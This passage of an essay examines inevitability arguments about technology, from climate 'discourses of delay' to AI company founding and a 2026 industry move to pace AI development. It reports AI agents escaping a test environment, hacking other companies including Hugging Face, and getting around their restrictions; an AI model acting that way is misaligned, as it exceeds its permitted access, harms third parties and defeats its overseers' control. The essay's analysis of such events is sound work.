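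They then used a second statistic to check that such differences were unlikely to be due to chance, used a program to group words that tend to occur together, and read the advertorials to see how the arguments were connected. One of the three main patterns they found was a frame they call "Fossil Fuel Savior". In it, climate change is an unavoidable risk of meeting consumers' demand for energy, only fossil fuels can meet that demand for the foreseeable future, and new technology will deal with the risk in the long run. A 2007 advertorial stated that coal, oil and gas "will remain indispensable" to meeting growth in demand through 2030.

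The advertorials set detailed benefits of energy, such as lighted homes and rising living standards, against undefined "risks of climate change". They applied the word "risk" to climate change or greenhouse gases once before the merger and 46 times from 2000 onwards. Supran and Oreskes compare this with tobacco advertising, except that cigarette companies told the public smoking was a free choice, while ExxonMobil told the public it had no real choice about fossil fuels.

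In three 2005 advertorials, ExxonMobil forecast that wind and solar power would meet about 1% of world energy demand by 2030. By 2024, wind and solar already produced about 15% of the world's electricity, or nearly 3% of all its energy even by the counting method least favourable to them. But ExxonMobil was right on its main point, since fossil fuels still supplied more than 80% of the world's energy.

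Supran and Oreskes cannot show how much the advertising contributed to that outcome, because they studied what the company wrote and not what its readers did. An advertisement for the general public would also mention consumers more often than a chemist's memo, even if nobody meant to mislead. But the internal papers show that the company knew what the advertorials seldom mentioned. A 1982 memo acknowledged the connection between Exxon's main business and rising carbon dioxide.

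Other companies and politicians make similar arguments. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. It sorts them into four groups: that acting is not our responsibility, that large changes are unnecessary, that the downsides of acting outweigh the benefits, and that acting is no longer possible.

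The benefits argument appears most plainly in what Lamb and colleagues call the "appeal to well-being", which they list under the question of cost. Their example is an official of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council, who warned that people would starve if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow, because tractors would run out of fuel. That is probably true of a sudden end, but a planned transition would take decades. The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg made a more serious version of the argument, that abandoning fossil fuels as fast as possible would slow the growth that has lifted billions of people out of poverty. People who use two other arguments on the list, "fossil fuel solutionism" and "technological optimism", make the harms look smaller by promising cleaner fuels or inventions such as electric airliners.

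*How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb et al., 2020) lists arguments for giving up on climate action, including that society can't reorganise itself on the necessary scale and that it is already too late. These inevitability claims could fulfil themselves if they persuaded voters to abandon policies that would have worked. Lamb and colleagues note that people then overlook measures many countries have already carried out, such as closing coal plants and insulating buildings.

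Lamb and colleagues drew up the list from their own knowledge and refined it with testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. The list doesn't measure how common the arguments are or how well they work. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026) reports a May 2024 survey suggesting that the public engages more with such arguments than with outright denial. Lamb grants that every argument on the list contains some truth and that people can make it in good faith, so calling an argument a "discourse of delay" doesn't refute it. Only evidence about growth and energy prices can settle whether Lomborg's claim about poverty is true.

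### What AI's promoters promise

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses it to represent people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The paper quotes his belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", and notes that he treats regulation and pessimism as the enemy. Andreessen also wrote that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is the most extreme form of premise B4 of the benefits argument, that delay would lose more than it saved.

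Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is more careful. He suggests that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He expects laboratory experiments and clinical trials to slow this progress, and he says that the risks could ruin everything. But he also writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them, while people can do a lot about the risks. This claims inevitability more clearly than the sentence *The Compulsory Imaginary* criticized. It also weakens the case for hurrying, because if the benefits are coming anyway, a delay to reduce the risks would only postpone them.

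Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published *The Future Is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. Days earlier, one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Zuckerberg promises everyone a "personal superintelligence" that works around the clock. It would help people sleep, lift weights and bake cookies with their daughters, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) summary. ThePrint adds that it would also teach skills, help run businesses and perhaps contribute to scientific discoveries.

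Zuckerberg's main argument is about who should control such systems. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, quote him as rejecting the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". A year earlier, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* called for sharing the benefits as broadly as possible. His argument is a reasonable objection to leaving superintelligence to one or two companies, but it doesn't answer people who think nobody should build it yet, since not building it would also avoid the concentration of power.

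### When a year's delay is worth it

To know whether delay costs more than it saves, we need to know how much it would reduce the danger. Suppose that a technology would bring the same benefit every year for N years, up to some fixed date, and that a catastrophe at the start would destroy all of it. The chance of catastrophe is p if people build it now, and p′ if they first spend a year making it safer. Counting in years of benefit:

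- Building now is worth (1 − p) × N
- Waiting a year is worth (1 − p′) × (N − 1)
- Waiting is better if p − p′ is greater than (1 − p′)/N

Since 1 − p′ can't be more than 1, waiting a year is always better if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1/N. If N is 100, this is one percentage point. With a 10% chance of catastrophe now, building at once gives 90 years of benefit on average. If a year's work reduces the chance to 8%, waiting gives 0.92 × 99, or about 91 years. If it reduces the chance only to 9.5%, waiting gives about 89.6 years, so building at once is better.

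In the earlier example, two years of safety research cut the risk of an AI system from 10% to 7%. By the same method, waiting is worth 0.93 × 98, or about 91 years, compared with 90 for not waiting, so the research would be worthwhile even though it delayed the benefits by two years. But the method doesn't justify waiting forever, because each further year has to remove about another percentage point of risk, which is impossible once the remaining risk is below 1%.

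Economists usually discount benefits, giving them less weight the later they come, and this raises the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first year accounts for about 3.1% of the century's total value, so the delay has to cut the risk by about three percentage points instead of one. A high rate is easier to defend for money than for lives, because future people may be richer.

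Andreessen's point about deaths can also be answered with numbers. About 62 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. But if that delay cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 1% of the 8.2 billion people now alive, or 82 million. The delay would save more lives than it lost even if AI could prevent all 62 million deaths.

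However, this counts every death equally, and a technology that ended ageing would give the survivors far more years of life. Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Under many of his assumptions, these people should accept even a high chance of catastrophe, although he often favours a short pause between developing the system and fully deploying it.

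Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The 1/N rule gives the same figure if the benefits last a billion years. Most of the disagreement about delay is therefore about whose lives count, and better forecasts of AI would not resolve it.

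A catastrophe would also destroy what people have without the new technology, and counting that loss means a smaller cut in risk is enough to justify a delay. If AI doubled the value of each year of life, a year's delay would lose only the added value for that year, while a catastrophe would lose the full doubled value for a century. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point.

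Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI. The delay might achieve nothing if researchers did no useful safety work in that year, or if other builders replaced the one that waited. But anyone who says that any delay would increase deaths overall is claiming to know that the reduction in risk is too small to offset the lives that earlier AI would have saved, and Andreessen's manifesto offers no evidence for this.

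### How promises become obligations

In the 1990s the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement to deliver it. The process usually goes like this:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology could do something valuable.
2. Governments or investors fund it, partly because they are afraid of missing out.
3. The promise becomes an agenda. People who want some of the money describe their own work in its terms, and other projects find it harder to get support.
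4. Funders, suppliers and competitors adopt shared milestones, and anyone who misses one seems to be falling behind.
5. The money already spent becomes a reason to continue. Nobody can get it back, but the people who asked for it would lose their jobs or reputations if the work stopped.

Everyone involved now thinks they have to do what was at first optional, although perhaps nobody ever decided that they had to.

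*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by Donald MacKenzie, describes a similar process in the history of American missiles. Early intercontinental missiles could miss by a mile or more, and the MX missile of the 1980s by about a hundred metres. MacKenzie argued that this improvement took decades of persuasion and was not simply the natural course of the technology. Guidance laboratories promised better gyroscopes, and parts of the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missile silos. Once both groups expected accuracy to improve, planners wrote the improvement into the requirements for the next missile.

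His best evidence is that engineers developed similar technology differently for airlines. Once inertial navigation was accurate enough to get an airliner across an ocean, airlines paid for reliability and low cost rather than more accuracy. The missile trend therefore depended on people who expected it to continue and paid for it. Their belief alone would not have been enough, since the gyroscopes also had to work.

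Sometimes the technology does not work well enough. The forecast of 1,000 American reactors made uranium look scarce, so breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, seemed necessary. The United States, France, Japan and several other countries spent tens of billions of dollars on them. Japan's Monju reactor started up in 1994 and leaked sodium the next year. The government abandoned it in 2016, after it had run for only about 250 days and cost more than a trillion yen. Uranium had stayed cheap, partly because utilities had built far fewer reactors than forecast.

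### Moore's law

Shared expectations have had much better results in the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 chip had 80 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years.

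Physics does not require a new generation of chips every two years. Making one takes new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and each of them loses money if it is ready long before the others. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a roadmap that set out what every part of a chip would need to achieve and by when. The roadmap became international later that decade and continued until 2016. Chip makers treated its dates as a minimum pace and tried to beat them. Moore said his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to it.

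*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, estimates that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a steady pace because companies kept hiring researchers, and they could justify the hiring because they expected the doubling to continue.

But coordination can't explain the whole trend. The doubling had been going on for more than 25 years before the industry had a formal roadmap, though companies were already using Moore's prediction informally. Transistors were also unusually well suited to such a trend, because for decades shrinking them made them faster and cheaper without making the chip run hotter. When that stopped in the mid-2000s, processor speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second, even though Intel had expected much higher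 speeds and had spent heavily trying to reach them. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising because they could still be made smaller.

Coordination probably explains much of the regularity of Moore's law and some of its speed. But it could not have produced the same trend in a technology where physics allowed less improvement. Airliner manufacturers, for example, could not have doubled the speed of their planes every two years by following a shared roadmap.

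### The money behind AGI

AI's nearest equivalent of Moore's law dates from 2020, when researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors fall predictably as companies give them more data and computing power. This gave investors a trend to plan around and made building larger data centres look like a reliable way to make progress towards AGI.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the prediction of AGI comes true by attracting resources. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join AI companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own firms. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and staff. He also points out that since the mid-twentieth century, people have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades. Because the predicted date is always five to twenty years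 away, it can justify investment now without anyone being held to it.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but the promise of AGI is so large, distant and vague that it is hard to test, and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. He draws on research by van Lente and colleagues, which found that technologies with many possible uses recover from disappointment more easily than those with a single purpose. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany that found a similar "lock-in" among governments, which need returns on their investments and have to fulfil their promises.

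These accounts explain how promises could attract money, but results also attract it. By 2026 people and companies were paying for AI systems on a large scale, and independent testers had recorded rapid progress on difficult tasks. Investors may have been responding to this rather than to prophecies about AGI. O'Sullivan's essay is an argument, and he doesn't try to estimate how much companies would have invested if nobody had mentioned AGI.

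Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year on buildings and equipment, 77% more than the year before. If all of it went on equipment that lasted five years, the companies would need about $145 billion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff. The need to recover this money gives them a strong reason to find uses for the equipment, whatever they think of AGI.

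The promise probably matters more to OpenAI than to Meta. Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, as PPC Land points out, but advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for its computers. He also controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could go on building even if few people believed him. OpenAI depends much more on outside investors. In 2025, O'Sullivan gave estimates of its value as high as $500 billion. According to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried in September 2026, the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay that price are betting on a far larger business than OpenAI has now.

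Promises of intelligent machines have attracted government money before, and the promises weren't kept. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The United States and Britain, afraid of falling behind, started programmes of their own, and the American one spent about $1 billion over a decade. The promised results included a vehicle that could drive itself across country and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. None of the three programmes achieved its main goals, and by the early 1990s the governments had shifted to other priorities. They had believed the promises and funded the work, but the methods and computers of the time weren't good enough.

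### Power stations for data centres

Electricity companies have also come to expect AI to grow. In 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The wide range matters to utilities because a gas-fired power station takes years to build and customers may pay for it over decades.

PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states in the eastern United States, forecast in January 2026 that its peak summer demand would rise from about 156 gigawatts that year to about 222 in 2036, mainly because of data centres. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when it needs them. For the year from June 2026 the price was $329 per megawatt per day, up from $29 two years earlier, and a cap kept it from going higher. Customers were therefore already paying for demand that PJM expected but did not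 yet have.

In December 2025 regulators in Georgia approved nearly 10 gigawatts of new capacity for the state's main utility, Georgia Power, which expected data centres to account for about 80% of the growth in demand. The regulators' own staff had warned that households could end up paying for unneeded power stations. Utilities like Georgia Power earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have a reason to believe high forecasts. If the data centres don't come, the company will probably look for others to buy its spare capacity, so a forecast that was too high at first could become more accurate.

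Forecasts of electricity demand have been badly wrong before. Until the early 1970s, American demand grew by about 7% a year, and utilities planned for this to continue. After the oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate. A utility that prepared for ten years of 7% growth and got 2.5% would have had about 50% more capacity than it needed. In Washington state, a group of public utilities started five nuclear plants and finished one. The surplus didn't create enough demand to rescue them, and in 1983 they defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

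Forecasters have also overestimated how much electricity computers would use. A 1999 article in Forbes predicted that the digital economy might use half of America's electricity within a decade, but its share stayed below 10%. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose by only about 6% because the equipment became much more efficient. The present growth is better established, since data centres' electricity use has risen sharply and some of the new sites are already running. However, nobody knows how much of the planned demand will appear.

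Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and then choose the best offer, so the requests add up to far more than anyone intends to build. By late 2025, large customers in Texas had asked for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the record peak demand on the state's main grid. In 2025, Ohio regulators ruled that new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

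## AI companies founded on the premise that someone would build it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails from the exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, the company the two men co-founded in December 2015.

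Altman was assuming that someone else would build the technology and that this other builder would be worse. He gave no argument for the first assumption, and he didn't consider whether a second project would make Google hurry. But Google was a real rival, since in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders openly aimed at general intelligence.

In June Altman sent Musk a plan. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI, a foundation would own it, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. They had also discussed a public letter calling for regulation. Altman proposed holding the letter until the laboratory was under way, because he suspected more people would then support it. Musk replied "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). Altman may have been right about the support, but the delay meant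 adding a competitor before asking for limits on the competition.

### How one rival became several

OpenAI's founders continued to express fear of DeepMind in their later emails. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Internal Tech Emails. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that they shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they argued, it made no sense to give Musk enough control of OpenAI to become a dictator himself.

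Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Entrepreneur, he put its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. That December he told the founders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 Altman was still writing that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

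In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field describes how the founders' emails came out piece by piece during the 2026 trial. Each side in a lawsuit chooses the emails that help it, but these emails are still better evidence of what the founders believed than anything they have said since, because the founders wrote them in private and before anyone knew who would win.

OpenAI's effect on Google became visible after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", and in April 2023 the company merged its two main AI laboratories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". So Altman was right that Google would build the technology, but OpenAI made Google move faster, contrary to R4. This pressure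 probably affected releases and spending more than the underlying science, since Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Amodei (2026) explains their choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. His case against not building it combines the benefits argument with the replaceability argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a careful company could set an example and start a "Race to the Top" on safety. He insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Anthropic described something closer to a race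 in a 2023 investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Anthropic had a first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. This is fair evidence for R2, at least for chatbots, since one company's restraint delayed them by months at most.

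In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and in the same month he incorporated his next company, xAI. At its launch he said he would pause AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence. By then Musk was complaining that OpenAI, which he had wanted as a counterweight to Google (Fortune 2023), had become a profit-seeking company tied to Microsoft. OpenAI's founders replied that he had told them they would fail, "started a competitor, and then sued us" (Fortune 2024).

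Musk was suspicious first of Google's co-founder Larry Page, then of Hassabis and then of Altman, and each time he concluded that he should back or build a competitor. Since he reached the same conclusion each time, the particular rival may not have been the main reason for it.

The replaceability argument also became truer with each new company. Suppose that every rival has an even chance of stopping if we stop, and that each decides independently. With one rival, the chance that somebody carries on is 50%. With two it is 75%, and with four about 94%. Altman had Google to point to in 2015. Musk in 2023 could point to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and he had helped to found one of them. (If the companies copy each other, one company's stopping could count for much more than these figures suggest.)

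### Whether warnings attracted the builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

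Nick Bostrom had called this kind of danger an "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). Pointing to an idea can increase the risk even when the idea is already public, because it tells people where to look. The clearest example is a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The warnings led the group to start a programme, but it never produced a usable weapon.

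Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) may have had a similar effect. Musk recommended it that summer and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom argues in the book that superintelligence could kill everyone and that whoever builds it first might gain a decisive advantage. An ambitious reader could take the second point as a reason to start an AI company.

Altman's remark was partly a gibe at Yudkowsky, a critic, and it conveniently makes him responsible for what Altman did. Yudkowsky had already said that OpenAI's launch wrecked a growing spirit of cooperation by shifting attention to who would get the technology. Most of the money invested in AI didn't depend on warnings about its dangers. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within two years Google, Facebook and Baidu had all built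 up large AI laboratories. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's, thought the fear of extinction was nonsense. DeepMind and OpenAI probably started a few years earlier because of the warnings, but the warnings don't explain the wider boom in AI.

Keeping quiet would have had its own risks. Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when he saw that their journals had stopped publishing on fission. The warnings about AI also brought people into safety research, and some of them later asked governments to help slow AI down. A warning is most likely to attract builders when it comes with a claim that nobody can stop the technology, as warnings often do. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) drew on more than 1,200 company statements, articles and other texts for *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, and note that supporters and critics alike present AI's advance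 as inevitable.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, it would publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

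Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" wouldn't have helped anyone. The company argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine that the change was a sign that Anthropic was going into triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

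The new condition is hard to meet. Amodei himself wrote in November that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company would stop only from a comfortable lead, and no company has one, none will stop. A promise to stop if the others stop would be more useful, since an assurance game requires nothing more. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic made roughly that promise in June, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse. That objection is also an inevitability claim, and it was untested, because nobody had yet asked all the rivals.

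The rewrite still has some merit. An unconditional promise doesn't reassure rivals who expect the company to break it under pressure, and Anthropic had at least admitted in advance what it would do.

### The calls to slow down

Attitudes changed in the summer. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

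A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Senior executives were among those who signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

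By 11 September Altman was telling his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He proposed three steps:

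1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He also set the condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

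Altman agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right", adding that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Hassabis also expressed support, but President Trump refused (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Mark Zuckerberg, the exception among the company heads, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

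In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to slow them down, they are in an assurance game, and their offer to admit evaluators supports this reading. Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology can be invented, someone will eventually invent it. He says this is why the companies talk about pacing AI rather than pausing it.

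Amodei's case for building AI rests only partly on the premise that someone else would build it. In January he called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not. If thezvi is right, Anthropic would keep building AI even without the argument that someone else will build it anyway.

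### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped the most work, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after further incidents in which its agents got around their restrictions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call this "a real competitive cost". They propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and raise the limits as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring a model's ability by perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

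Anthropic at first kept releasing models after Amodei's September essay. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more models on 9 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, though smaller-scale research continued (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

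Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside the company saw the original date. But the blogger also found that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the delay was probably real, and Anthropic made it without any promise from its rivals, even though the February policy would have allowed it to proceed without one.

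Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI can improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, or less if researchers made progress with older models while they waited. Six of the longer waits would add 360 to 540 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the legal requirement might provide roughly that much time.

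Google shows the largest gap between words and visible action. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases don't show how much testing Google did or how fast it is training its next model, so they don't prove that Hassabis was insincere. Musk's two remarks committed xAI to nothing. Meta, which rejected the general call, had at least delayed a model.

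Freedom Bunker also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objects that Amodei would give officials the power to shut models down without asking who controls those officials, and that large companies would write the rules and keep smaller ones out. Anthropic would certainly find a legal limit easier to accept if it also bound OpenAI and Google. That preference serves its commercial interest, but a company in an assurance game, willing to hold back if the others do, would want the same thing.

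### Whether a careful company makes the others more careful

Anthropic's best defence is that it changes how other AI companies behave. Amodei claims that by operating carefully, Anthropic could reduce the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Suppose the other companies pose a 20% risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's example cuts that risk by a tenth, to 18%. Anthropic then reduces the total risk only if its own models and the speed it adds to the others' work add less than two percentage points.

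Nobody can measure either side of that comparison, but there is evidence that companies copy each other. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. He has an interest in saying this, but the public record gives him some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies resembling Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within eight months of its release. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such policies, and Anthropic backed the bill.

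The companies copied the exceptions as well. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company also may not need to lead to set an example. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works "to some extent" from behind, and that being ahead "accelerates the field". As thezvi argues, Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

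Outside evaluation is the strongest recent argument in the companies' defence. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment within a day, and METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which was probably unwelcome news for a company about to limit self-improvement. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect.

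## The claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Amodei's condition for slowing down was that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Whether American companies can slow down therefore depends partly on what people in Washington believe about China. Many believe the two countries are already racing to AGI or superintelligence, and that whichever gets there first will dominate the other permanently.

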